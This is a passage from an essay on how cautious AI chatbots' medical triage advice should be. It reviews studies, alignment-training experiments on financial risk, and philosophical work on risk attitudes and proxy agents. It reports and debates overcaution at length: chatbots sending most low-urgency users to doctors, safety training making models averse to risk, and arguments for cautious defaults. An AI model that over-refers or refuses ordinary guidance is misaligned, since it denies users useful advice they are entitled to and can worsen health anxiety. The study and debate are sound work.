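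The relabelling corrected the chatbots' levels without adding medical knowledge, much as recalibration corrects a fracture score. But the rules have been tested only on new descriptions of old cases. They could also make some misses worse. If a rule changed "within 48 hours" to "within a week", a patient whose emergency the chatbot had already underestimated would wait even longer, and the share of emergencies recognised would not change.

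This analysis shows that ranking was not the main problem, but it cannot distinguish inflated probabilities from a low threshold for acting. A chatbot that doubles the odds of every emergency and acts at odds of 1 to 10 gives the same advice as one that has the odds right and acts at 1 to 20. Both rank patients perfectly, and the same relabelling would correct both. To tell them apart, researchers would need the chatbots' probabilities as well as their recommendations.

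### Why ChatGPT Health missed half the emergencies

ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, seems to have the opposite problem. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it between 9 and 11 January 2026, soon after its launch, when it apparently ran on a small version of GPT-5. They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and sex, which gave 960 responses. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies.

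Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), an announcement from the researchers' own institution, reports that ChatGPT Health under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. A reader could easily take this as a rate for emergencies in general, but it comes from 64 responses about two conditions, which cannot establish one. One patient had an asthma attack that was getting worse despite repeated use of an inhaler, and the tool under-triaged 28 of the 32 versions. The other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and it under-triaged 5 of 32. In another 128 responses, about a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, it under-triaged none. Across all six conditions, it under-triaged 33 of 192, or 17%.

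The study also found that ChatGPT Health was often over-cautious. It recommended a doctor or a hospital in 65% of responses about patients who could safely stay at home. This share was 34% when the message included test results and vital signs, and 95% when it described only symptoms. Across all cases with a single right answer, 119 of the 162 errors (73%) were recommendations for more urgent care than the patient needed.

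The choice of emergencies probably explains much of the gap between 52% and 5.5%. Weilnhammer and colleagues used 28 emergencies, while Ramaswamy and colleagues used two, both of which depended on noticing that a patient who seemed stable was getting worse. In both studies, the chatbots did worst when an emergency lacked its best-known signs. ChatGPT Health repeatedly told an asthma patient that speaking in full sentences was a good sign, while also describing the attack as unstable.

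The answer format may have contributed. ChatGPT Health had to choose between recommending an emergency department visit now and a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. Some of its explanations called for "prompt treatment", which suggests same-day care, but this was not an option.

The choice of emergencies cannot fully explain ChatGPT Health's results. According to Weilnhammer and colleagues, OpenEvidence, another medical AI tool, did better on the same test, missing only 12.5% of the emergencies. ChatGPT Health's smaller model may be part of the reason, as may any instructions and safeguards OpenAI had added. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested models directly, without the additions of a consumer product.

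Ramaswamy and colleagues also come close to testing whether caution responds to a user's circumstances. Some messages mentioned an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance or transport, which makes a needless visit a greater burden. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 9.6% of responses with such an obstacle and 7.1% without one, a difference that could easily be chance. It shifted in 13.3% of responses when someone in the story had played down the symptoms and in 3.3% otherwise, although another person's opinion is usually weaker evidence than the symptoms. This looks like population-level caution, because the advice hardly responded to the burden a visit would place on the user.

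### Minor complaints

ChatGPT has performed worst on cases that don't need a doctor, such as most sore throats and strained tendons. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 22 ChatGPT models 45 real patients' descriptions of their symptoms, ten times each. The models had to recommend emergency care, an ordinary appointment or self-care. The most accurate model, o1-mini from 2024, was right 74% of the time, and newer models were not better overall.

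That 74% is only seven percentage points above what a program would score by telling everyone to make an appointment. Of the 45 cases, 30 needed an ordinary appointment, 13 needed only self-care and two were emergencies, so such a program would be right 67% of the time. Many of the models did little more than recommend appointments. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports that only a few, including o3 and GPT-5, ever recommended self-care, and that 70% of all errors occurred in the self-care cases. Kopka objects in the same article that advice "no longer offers any real guidance" if it is almost always the same.

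The models that did recommend self-care did so inconsistently. GPT-5 gave both right and wrong answers to the same description in 42% of cases. Repeating each question and keeping the least urgent answer, a crude way of raising the action threshold, improved accuracy on self-care cases by 14 percentage points. The researchers warn users not to try this because it could hide a real emergency.

A better prompt also helps models recognise self-care cases. Kopka and Feufel, in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (2026), gave the same 45 cases to ten models. They tested six in May 2025 and the other four, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each with and without extended reasoning, in February 2026. With an ordinary prompt, the models recognised 13.4% of self-care cases. The figure rose to 29.8% with a prompt that told them to ask whether the situation matched any typical cases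 they knew, recall what people usually decide in such cases, and imagine carrying out that decision.

In effect, the prompt is an instruction to find a reference class before answering. The improvement suggests that the models had relevant knowledge they weren't using, although it doesn't show whether the prompt changed their probabilities or their thresholds. But the prompt changed the scores of the newest model, GPT-5.2, by less than two points. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.2 was right 58% of the time without extended reasoning and 52% with it, compared with 64% and 71% for GPT-5.1.

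Chatbots from other companies are cautious too. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), collected 227 real questions from online medical services. Two raters judged 34% of the questions low urgency, 48% intermediate and 18% high. In July 2025, the researchers put the questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3, and 97% of the answers recommended a medical professional.

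This includes sensible advice to see a doctor if the symptoms get worse. But GPT-4o gave an unconditional or urgent referral in all but 27 of its answers, and 77 of the questions were of low urgency. It therefore referred at least 50 of those 77 people to a doctor they probably didn't need.

All four models recommended care more strongly for more urgent questions, but they differed widely in how readily they recommended urgent care. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 87 urgent referrals, although only 40 questions were highly urgent. GPT-4o gave 23, so at least 17 of the 40 highly urgent questions did not get one, which shows that a chatbot can send nearly everyone to a doctor and still not convey urgency in many of the cases that need it.

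Reis and colleagues think the frequent disclaimers suggest that developers are aware of their liability. But the disclaimers are weak evidence that liability causes the caution. A model trained on ordinary health websites, which are full of advice to see a doctor, might add the same disclaimers even if nobody could sue its developer.

### How alignment training affects financial risk

Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the over-caution they found. The models' training text may contain too many stories of mental illness getting worse, which would inflate the probability. Alternatively, safety training may have made the models more averse to risk, which would lower the threshold.

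Researchers can study the threshold alone in experiments with money, because they can state the odds. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, offered language models a bet with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the stake. Each dollar bet gains about 15 cents on average, so someone who cared only about the average would bet everything.

The researchers then trained five models on about 180 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. A small Mistral model bet an average of $5.65 out of $10 before this training and $1.05 after it. When the trained model had $100 to bet, it bet nothing. Across the five models, which included GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, a 10% rise in scores on a test of ethical answers was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in willingness to take risks. The stated odds stayed the same throughout, so the training more likely changed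 how the models weighed gains and losses than how they judged the probability.

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that this caution is hard to reverse. Even when they told the fully trained Mistral model to love risk, it bet nothing. But a version trained only to be harmless bet $9.00 under the same instruction, more than the untrained model's $8.16. The full training may have changed more than Mistral's attitude to risk, since the model's score on a test of recognising sentiment fell from 70% to 17%. The other four models became more cautious without such a drop.

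Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, found models much more flexible. They gave six small models a 13-question test that financial planners use to measure clients' risk tolerance. All six scored as average by default. Llama 3.1 scored 27.8 before its developer trained it to follow instructions and 25.6 afterwards, a small shift toward caution, as Ouyang and colleagues would predict. But the trained version was easier to steer. It scored 14.7 when told to be cautious and 42.2 when told to be aggressive, compared with 21.4 and 31.2 for the earlier version.

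Neither paper tested medical advice, and most of the models were small or old. Still, the results suggest that safety training can unintentionally make a model more cautious, and that developers can often adjust how cautious it is.

### The people who ask

The right level of caution also depends on who is asking. People who ask a chatbot medical questions are a different reference class from the general public or the patients in a clinic. Someone who collapses with a stroke doesn't open a chatbot, so the most obvious emergencies are presumably rare among the questions. Many of the people asking are worried. Guo and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the users of symptom-checking apps had clinically relevant levels of health anxiety. A chatbot user may therefore be less likely to have a serious illness than a clinic patient who describes the same symptom.

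Other differences suggest the opposite. Reis and colleagues cite a survey suggesting that people without a regular doctor are especially likely to ask a chatbot, and their illnesses may have gone untreated for longer. Some people in a psychiatric emergency also don't realise they are ill. A person with mania might ask for help with a grand business plan and never mention their health.

None of the triage studies measured the mix of cases that chatbots receive. Emergencies made up a quarter of the psychiatric cases because the researchers wanted equal numbers at each triage level. Kopka and Feufel's cases matched the mix of complaints in a national survey of visits to American doctors, so they reflect people who had already decided to see a doctor. Reis and colleagues used questions people had sent to doctors online, but kept only 227 of the 1,000 they sampled.

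The mix of cases matters because it sets the base rate. A message that triples the odds of an emergency raises the probability to 50% if a quarter of users have emergencies, but only to about 3% if 1% do. A developer that tuned its chatbot to do well on a test with 25% emergencies could therefore make it far too cautious for its real users.

The mix of users also changes what the psychiatric study's error rates would mean in practice. Take 10,000 users, of whom 7,500 need only routine care, 2,000 need an assessment within a week, 400 need one within 48 hours and 100 (1%) have an emergency. This mix is invented but probably closer to reality than four equal groups. At the study's average error rates, the chatbots would miss between five and six emergencies and give 5,833 people advice that was too urgent. That is about 1,050 over-triaged people for each missed emergency, compared with 33 in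 the study.

The advice to seek help immediately would also mean much less. In the study, almost two thirds of the cases that received this advice were emergencies. In the invented mix, the chatbots would give it to about 400 people, and only about 95 of them would have one. (The study's published averages imply these figures.)

Real messages are also much shorter. The artificial psychiatric messages had a median of 564 words, whereas the real questions Reis and colleagues collected averaged 61 to 74 words, depending on urgency. With so little information, a chatbot has to rely more on the base rate among its users, which nobody has published.

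### Whether excess caution does harm

Guo and colleagues argue that over-cautious health advice is unethical and dangerous, particularly for people with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). They call the problem over-alignment. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Many of the people who ask chatbots about their health are unusually anxious.
2. Warnings about unlikely dangers encourage them to keep checking their symptoms and asking for reassurance.
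3. This makes the anxiety worse, and it can lead to needless tests, excessive cleaning or even avoidance of doctors.
4. The caution partly serves to protect the developer from liability.
5. So the developer treats vulnerable users as a means of protecting itself.

The second and third steps have some support. In a 2016 study the paper cites, people with high health anxiety felt worse after checking their symptoms online, while people with low anxiety felt relieved. The same cautious answer can therefore help one user and harm another, which is a problem for any single level of caution.

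The paper's own evidence is limited. Two of its authors, who have or had OCD, wrote 21 questions based on their own worries, and one of them labelled the answers. By that author's count, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended an unnecessary medical visit in 52% of its answers, GPT-5 in 19% and Qwen in none. In one question, a user wasn't sure whether a passing dog had touched them. Gemini recommended washing any area exposed to saliva and immediately contacting medical authorities about rabies. A second person labelled ten of the answers, and the two labellers agreed only moderately.

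The claim about liability has even less support, because the paper doesn't test it. Guo and colleagues also offer a more innocent explanation. If a model is bad at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones, its developer has to set a low threshold to catch most of the dangerous ones, which causes false alarms. If this is right, caution should fall as models improve, even if the law doesn't change.

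The obvious defence of caution is that a missed emergency can kill someone, while a needless appointment usually wastes an afternoon and some money. Guo and colleagues reply that it is wrong to sacrifice vulnerable people for everyone else's safety. But a less cautious policy would also sacrifice the people whose emergencies it missed. Guo and colleagues' better argument is that the wording of a question often reveals anxiety, so a chatbot could reassure anxious users without becoming less careful with others. This would work for the passing dog, where there was almost no danger, but it is riskier for chest pain, because anxious people have heart attacks too.

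The defence also justifies less of the over-caution than it seems to. In the invented mix, only about 300 of the 5,833 over-triaged people would be told they needed help immediately, and the rest would be told to see someone sooner than necessary. In the psychiatric study, the chatbots rated every emergency as "within 24 to 48 hours" or more urgent, so telling people with routine problems to get an assessment within a week caught no emergencies. But an emergency might look routine in a short, incomplete message, and some of this caution could then be useful.

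Lowering the threshold for recommending a doctor could also lead to more untreated emergencies. Clinicians in Nairobi started to ignore an AI tool's alerts when they came too often, and users may likewise ignore a chatbot that always recommends a doctor.

Kopka and Feufel's results allow a rough estimate of the trade-off between needless visits and missed emergencies. Their better prompt raised accuracy on self-care cases by 16.4 percentage points, but the models then sent 2% of emergencies to an ordinary appointment, compared with none before. If 7,500 of 10,000 users had minor complaints and 100 had emergencies, the prompt would spare about 1,230 people a needless visit and misdirect two people with emergencies. That is about 600 needless visits avoided for each additional missed emergency. The estimate is very uncertain, because the 2% comes from four wrong answers about only two emergency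 cases. If it were right, only someone who considered a missed emergency more than about 600 times as bad as a needless visit should prefer the more cautious prompt.

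## Whose attitude to risk should set the level of caution

Two people can agree that a missed emergency is 600 times as bad as a needless visit, and agree on how likely each is, but reasonably want different advice. They may differ in risk attitude, which is how much weight a person gives to bad outcomes compared with good ones when it is uncertain which will happen.

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, describes a patient who values every year of life equally and can choose between two treatments. The first shortens the patient's life by two years for certain. The second has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it. The second treatment takes away 1.8 years on average, so someone who cares only about the average will choose it. Someone else may accept a slightly worse average to rule out losing 18 years. Neither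 seems to be making a mistake, and a better estimate of the 10% wouldn't settle their disagreement.

The rule that a person should act when p > H / (H + B) leaves no room for this difference, because it compares averages. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, uses a theory that does leave room for it. Each person has a risk function r, where r(q) is the weight they give to a benefit that has probability q. For an option with two possible outcomes,

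value = worse outcome + r(probability of the better outcome) × (better outcome − worse outcome).

A risk-neutral person has r(q) = q, which gives the ordinary average. A risk-avoidant person might have r(q) = q². For that person, the second treatment is worth −18 + 0.9² × 18 ≈ −3.4 years, which is worse than losing two years for certain.

The same theory changes the action threshold. For someone who may have a disease, the better possibility is being healthy, which has probability 1 − p. Working out the value of acting and of not acting, and comparing them, shows that acting is better when

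r(1 − p) < B / (H + B).

If B is nine times H, the right-hand side is 0.9. The threshold is then 10% for a risk-neutral person, as before. For a risk-avoidant person with r(q) = q², it is 1 − √0.9, or 5.1%. For a risk-inclined person with r(q) = √q, it is 19%. So if these three people each have an 8% chance of having the disease and agree on how bad each outcome would be, the risk-avoidant person should act and the other two should wait.

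Risk avoidance doesn't always favour treatment. A risk-avoidant person may have more reason to refuse an operation that occasionally kills patients.

### The moral proxy problem

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whose attitude to risk an artificial agent, such as a self-driving car or a nursing robot, should adopt. She calls this the moral proxy problem. Her argument has seven steps:

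1. Artificial agents can't yet bear moral responsibility, so they act as proxies for human beings.
2. An agent might be a proxy for its user, or for a designer or regulator who controls how many such agents behave.
3. Reasonable people are often risk averse in a single choice, even about things whose value simply adds up, such as lives.
4. A proxy for a user should therefore copy this aversion, or let the user set it.
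5. A designer or regulator settles many similar choices at once. If the choices are independent, the option with the better average almost certainly gives the better total.
6. A proxy for a designer or regulator should therefore be risk neutral in each choice.
7. The two designs sometimes choose differently in the same situation, so someone has to decide whom the agent is a proxy for.

The case for the third step is an example in which a rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Going to the second would save 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks many people would choose the first, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. She finds it even harder to object to that choice if the chance of saving three is only 34%, although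 the average is still slightly above one.

Much of the argument depends on this appeal to intuition. Someone who thinks that rational people must maximise the average can avoid the problem by rejecting the third step. Thoma points out that the standard approach to designing artificial agents already assumes this view. Designers specify a score for how well the agent achieves its goals, then program or train the agent to maximise the average score.

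### One bet and a hundred bets

Suppose someone offers a bet with equal chances of winning 200 and losing 100, like one the economist Paul Samuelson discussed in 1963. The average gain is 50, but a person who takes the bet once has a 50% chance of losing 100, and many people would refuse it.

If the person takes the bet 100 times and wins w times, the total is

200w − 100(100 − w) = 300w − 10,000.

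The total is negative only if w, the number of wins, is 33 or less. The chance of so few wins in 100 independent bets is about 0.04%, and the average total is a gain of 5,000. With only ten bets, the chance of an overall loss is 17%.

The rescue case has the same structure. Compared with the safe choice, the risky one saves either two more people or one fewer. Over 100 independent rescues, always taking the risk saves 150 people on average instead of 100, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is again one in 2,300. A regulator who insisted on the safe choice every time would almost certainly cause more deaths.

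Thoma's driving example has much smaller probabilities. A self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A cautious driver might stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such situations, staying in lane would kill 300 people on average and changing lanes would kill 200.

Some choices also recur often enough for a single user's good and bad outcomes to average out. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reproduces an investment firm's comparison of model portfolios from 1970 to 2014. An initial $10,000 would have grown to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio, whose largest loss along the way was 14%, and $892,000 in the aggressive one, whose largest loss was 44%. An investor who always avoids short-term risk may therefore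 retire with much less money. Few people face enough decisions about major surgery for their outcomes to average out.

### Shared errors and separate losses

Thoma assumes that the choices are independent, which may not be true of copies of one model. Whether one user's chest pain is a heart attack has almost no bearing on whether another's is. But if a model underestimates the risk for women with chest pain, it will do so for every woman who asks.

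Suppose a designer believes that each bet has a 50% chance of winning. But because of an error the model makes everywhere, the chance is either 30% for every bet or 70% for every bet, with equal probability. A single bet still has a 50% chance of winning, but the chance of an overall loss after 100 bets is now 39%, instead of one in 2,300. After 10,000 bets it is practically 50%, the same as for one bet, and the loss would be about 100,000. With an error like this, taking more bets increases the amount at risk without making the gamble safer.

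Different models can make the same error. Seven of the fifteen chatbots in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study underestimated the same emergency. Copies of a single model would presumably give the same answer even more often.

Shared errors weaken the case for risk neutrality, though they don't show that a system should be risk averse on its users' behalf. The designer may be facing one enormous gamble, and would then have as much reason for caution as a user facing a small one. The designer can reduce the danger by releasing the system gradually, recording what happens to users and correcting the probabilities, but only if the outcomes become known soon enough.

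Even if the bets are fully independent, a good total may matter little to individual users. If 100 people each take the bet once, they will almost certainly gain as a group, but about 50 of them will each lose 100. If they agreed to share their winnings, each would almost certainly gain, and even very cautious people might join. This works for money, which an insurer can pool, but not for years of life. Thoma accepts that a risk-neutral design does not change the odds of each separate choice, so a risk-averse user would have no reason to endorse it.

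The rescue case is different because it offers an argument for risk neutrality that doesn't depend on averaging. Suppose four people know that one of them will be in the first accident and three in the second, but not who will be where. If the team always goes to the first accident, each has a 25% chance of survival. If it always goes to the second, each has a 37.5% chance. Someone who cares only about surviving should prefer the higher chance, whatever their attitude to risk. This argument doesn't settle the patient's choice between treatments, because the patient could lose no years, two years or 18 years, rather than simply survive or die. Risk neutrality therefore seems easier to defend for an ambulance service than for a chatbot that advises people about their own health.

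### Arguments for each side

Thoma gives two main arguments for following the user's attitude. One is that reasonable people disagree about how much risk to take, and governments and technology companies should not impose one answer. The other is that it would be unfair to hold the owner of a self-driving car responsible for a driving choice that makes sense only as part of a policy for thousands of cars. The owner decides to use the car, may see the harm it causes, and has to live with the memory.

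Designers, by contrast, settle thousands of choices at once. To build a risk-averse car, they would have to ignore the extra deaths that their decision would almost certainly cause. Thoma also discusses an argument from luck by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin. Two people may own identical cars and use them in the same way, but only one may ever meet a stumbling pedestrian. Since it seems unfair to blame only the unlucky owner, responsibility might belong to all the owners together, or to the company. The company would then have a stronger claim to choose the attitude to risk. But this would give companies or governments control over decisions that individuals used to make for themselves.

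Saying that users and designers share responsibility does not settle which attitude to risk to build into the aid. Thoma adds that each could object to being blamed for a choice that was justified only from the other's point of view. This objection seems weaker when the user can choose a setting, because the designers can be held responsible for the range of settings they offer and the user for choosing among them.

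In a shorter article, Thoma says the right answer may vary with context. For medical advice, there is a strong case for using the user's own attitude to risk, since the user bears most of the consequences. The case is weaker when other people bear some of them, for instance when a needless call takes an ambulance away from someone else. Chatbots that over-triage most users may be following neither approach and, in effect, treating everyone as highly risk averse.

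### Choosing for someone whose attitude is unknown

Buchak defends a version of this last policy. Imagine an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would slightly ease a pulled muscle. The acquaintance could reasonably choose either for himself, but Buchak thinks someone choosing for him without knowing his attitude to risk should choose ice.

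Buchak's general principle is to assume that the person one is choosing for has "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason". If the person's actual attitude is known, one should follow that instead. She contrasts this with buying ice cream for someone whose tastes are unknown. Learning that most people prefer chocolate would be a reason to buy chocolate, but the fact that most people would take a risk isn't a good enough reason to take it for someone who might belong to a sizable minority that would refuse.

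"Within reason" rules out extreme attitudes, such as that of a person who never leaves home for fear of a car accident. Buchak accepts that there may be no precise line between reasonable and unreasonable attitudes, which leaves a developer with a lot of discretion. If r(q) = q² is the most risk-avoidant reasonable function, the 10% threshold from the earlier example becomes 5.1% for a user whose attitude is unknown. If r(q) = q³ is also reasonable, the threshold becomes 3.5%.

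Buchak argues that caution should be the default because no reasonable person could fault someone for choosing too safe an option on their behalf. In her example, a carpool driver discovers that the seatbelts in the back are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them without working belts, but not to repair the belts and arrive late.

Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that people can reasonably complain about lost opportunities too. A financial planner who is more cautious than a client deprives that client of a chance at higher returns. Assuming that this matters less than exposing the client to a loss is already a strongly risk-averse view. The seatbelt example is persuasive partly because being late usually does little harm. The reasoning is less convincing for a chatbot that keeps telling an anxious user to go to hospital.

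A safe choice can also leave someone in an unacceptable position. According to *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Hecht argues that it can be permissible to gamble on behalf of a vulnerable person if the gamble offers them a chance at a minimally decent life. Jonker draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that vulnerability is an especially strong reason for caution. Both could be right about different cases, because caution protects someone who has just enough to live on but may do little for someone whose safe option is already terrible.

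Buchak presents her principle as a description of norms that people already accept, but the evidence on how people behave is mixed. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu (2020), which found that the choices people make for others have little to do with what they predict those others would choose. People are more cautious for others than for themselves in some contexts and less cautious in other contexts. This makes the norm harder to take for granted, but it does not refute Buchak, because people can break a norm they accept.

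Philosophers also disagree about what a decision-maker should do when they know the affected person's attitude to risk. Bovens thinks the decision-maker may reasonably be more cautious than that person, because the decision-maker would feel responsible for a bad result. If that is right, a doctor or a developer may sometimes decline to take a risk that a patient or user would accept.

Later work has extended the debate to groups. Some have argued that decisions that mainly affect future people should be risk avoidant, since nobody knows those people's attitudes to risk. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen objects that no known way of combining different people's claims gives acceptable results when used to support this conclusion. Mogensen writes about future generations, but a developer that sets one default for millions of users is also choosing for a group, so a principle drawn from a case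 about one acquaintance's shoulder doesn't automatically apply.

In a conference talk, Buchak (2026) connects taking risks for one person more closely with distributing benefits and burdens among many. She proposes a general scheme, covering both known and unknown attitudes to risk, that can be filled in several ways. This could supply a justification that her original principle lacked. She would still have to explain why a person's stated wish to take a risk should override concern about how badly it might turn out for them.

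### Proxy agents and off-the-shelf tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose research OpenAI funded, describe two ways to design AI agents that make decisions for people. A *proxy agent* represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. An *off-the-shelf tool* is designed to produce good results, and its developer sets or tightly limits its attitude to risk. The tool's user may still choose from a menu of risk attitudes, as pension customers do when a provider offers conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios. The provider might not offer an all-share portfolio, even to customers who want one.

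The better design depends partly on why risk attitudes matter to people. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's savings and wins. The client has still lost something if they valued security for its own sake, but not if their caution was only a strategy for ending up with enough money. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* argues that the case for copying a person's attitude is clear when it reflects something the person values in itself, but doubtful when it is only a strategy. A cautious person might even prefer a bolder adviser. People may be cautious for both reasons, and the two are hard to tell apart.

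The system's role also matters. An assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in someone's name should probably behave much as that person would, because others will treat its actions as the person's own. But a route planner only has to get its user to the right place at a reasonable time.

Under either design, a developer can still refuse some of what users want. A user who hates being late might like a car that drives 30 miles an hour over the speed limit, but that would endanger other people too. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore consider intermediate designs, such as copying the user's attitude within fixed limits, or starting from a default that the user can partly change.

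### Measuring a person's attitude to risk

A proxy agent needs a reliable measure of its user's attitude to risk, which is surprisingly difficult to get. In a 2002 experiment, Holt and Laury asked people to choose between a safe and a risky lottery ten times. The safe one paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize was the same in both lotteries and rose from 10% in the first pair to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person would switch to the risky lottery at the fifth pair, where its average payout first becomes higher. Depending on the version of the experiment, 56% to 81% of participants were risk averse, 13% to 29% were neutral and 6% to 15% were risk seeking.

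Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against using hypothetical lotteries like these to adapt an AI agent to its user. People are more cautious when the money is real. They also become more cautious as real stakes rise, but they don't foresee this when the choices are hypothetical. In a 2014 review, Holt and Laury reported that different methods of measuring risk aversion even rank the same participants differently. Researchers could correct a shift in the overall level of risk aversion, much as they recalibrate a fracture score, but that kind of adjustment can't fix an inconsistent ranking.

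Observing what people do avoids some of these problems. For example, an investment assistant could study a user's past trades. But the records may not show which alternatives the user considered, and the assistant could mistake a careless choice for a deliberate one.

A simple question seems to work better than the lotteries. Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 Germans to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and the answers predicted how people behaved in experiments with real payoffs. They also asked about specific areas, including health, driving and money. The correlations between areas were about 0.5, and one common factor explained about 60% of the variation. Someone's caution with money is therefore some evidence of their caution about health, but a system that assumed the two were the same would often be wrong.

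Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest using the general question to sort users into five classes. An assistant might tell people who answer 0 or 1 to arrive six hours before an international flight, those who answer 4 to 6 three hours before, and those who answer 9 or 10 one hour before. It could then adjust its advice about flights as it observed the user's choices, without changing its advice about health. Average attitudes in the user's age group or sex could be a starting point, though this raises its own problems.

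The hours are illustrations, and nobody has established which medical threshold suits a person who answers 3. The question also doesn't separate attitudes to risk from the value people place on outcomes. Someone may answer 3 because they dislike uncertainty or because they think a missed emergency would be especially bad. A system that asked about both could count the same caution twice. Suppose a user's answers imply that B is 19 times H, which gives a threshold of 5%. If the system also applied r(q) = q² because the user seemed cautious, the threshold would fall to 2.5%.

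A rough measure may still be good enough, because a person's attitude affects the advice only when the risk is near the threshold. With B nine times H, the three attitudes in the earlier example give thresholds of 5.1%, 10% and 19%. Under all three, a user with a 2% risk should wait and one with a 40% risk should act. Which of the three attitudes the user has changes the advice only if the risk is between 5.1% and 19%.

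## What to assume about a user who has said little

A chatbot that has almost no information about a user can't tell whether their risk is near the threshold. A user might write only that their calf has been sore since yesterday and ask whether it could be a blood clot. To answer, the chatbot needs a default population, the group it assumes a user belongs to until the user provides more information.

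Suppose the risk of a clot is 12% for people who have had an operation or spent several days in bed in the past month, and 2% for everyone else. Half of the people who send this message are in the higher-risk group. Missing a clot is nine times as bad as a needless scan, so a scan today is justified if the risk is above 10%. Among all people with a sore calf, a tenth are in the higher-risk group, so the average risk is 3%. In the user's country the share is a fifth, so the average is 4%. All of these numbers are invented, including the shares behind the first two rows below.

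| Default population | Assumed risk | Advice | Missed clots per 1,000 askers | Needless scans per 1,000 askers | Total harm, in needless scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a sore calf | 3% | Wait | 70 | 0 | 630 |
| People in the user's country | 4% | Wait | 70 | 0 | 630 |
| People who ask this question | 7% | Wait | 70 | 0 | 630 |
| The most vulnerable plausible user | 12% | Scan | 0 | 930 | 930 |
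| None until the user answers a question | 2% or 12% | Depends on the answer | 10 | 440 | 530 |

The first three defaults give different risks but the same advice, so replacing the global figure with a national one would improve the estimate without helping any user. The best of the three, 7%, is perfectly calibrated for the people who ask, but none of them actually has that risk. The aid would not recommend a scan to any of them, though half should have one.

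If the aid assumes that each of these users is the most vulnerable plausible one, it finds every clot but, at this threshold, does more harm than scanning nobody. It would do less harm only if a missed clot were more than about 13 times as bad as a needless scan. It is also unclear who the most vulnerable plausible user is. Someone who has cancer and is recovering from an operation may have a risk well above 12%, and a few such people presumably ask too.

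This default is easy to confuse with Buchak's principle of choosing cautiously for a stranger, which lowers the threshold without changing the probability. A developer who assumed that a user was both at high risk and very risk-avoidant would add caution twice.

### What one question is worth

The chatbot could ask whether the user has had an operation or spent several days in bed in the past month. Compared with scanning nobody, asking lowers the total harm from 630 to 530, or by a tenth of a needless scan per user. If a needless scan takes four hours, the question is worth 24 minutes of each user's time, far more than it takes to answer. Compared with scanning everybody, the question is worth four times as much.

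An answer, like race in a clinical score, has this kind of value only if it could change the advice. A question is also worth little when the important answer is rare. If only one user in 100 had recently had an operation or been bedridden, asking would be worth about 29 seconds per user. A chatbot that asked about every rare risk factor would soon waste more time than it saved.

Wrong answers quickly reduce the question's value. If one in ten people in each group answers wrongly, the average risk among those who say yes is 11%, and the question is worth half as much. If one in five answers wrongly, that average falls to 10%, which is exactly the threshold, and the question is worth nothing.

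Some people won't answer at all, and others don't know the answer, for example whether cancer runs in their family. The last row of the table therefore needs a default for people who stay silent. Their silence may be evidence of their risk. Suppose 10% of low-risk users and 60% of high-risk users don't reply, perhaps because they feel too ill to keep typing. Of 1,000 users split evenly between the two groups, 50 low-risk and 300 high-risk people are then silent. Their average risk is 10.6%, so the default for them should be a scan. If the percentages were the other way round, their average risk would be 3.4% and they should wait.

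A chatbot can often avoid making assumptions about the user by giving conditional advice. It could tell the user to get a scan today if they have recently had an operation or been in bed for days, and otherwise to wait and watch for swelling. The user doesn't have to reply, and if everyone applies the advice correctly, the result is as good as asking. Conditional advice works less well when several facts matter at once, since five yes-or-no facts make 32 combinations. In an obvious emergency, the chatbot should give the urgent advice first and ask questions afterwards.

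### The defaults in OpenAI's Model Spec

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, sets an explicit default that models should generally assume users have "goals and preferences similar to an average, reasonable human ...". This default concerns what people want, so it bears on the threshold but does not settle which population should supply the probability of a blood clot. An average preference can also fail in the same way as an average risk, because a threshold that suits the average user may suit few others.

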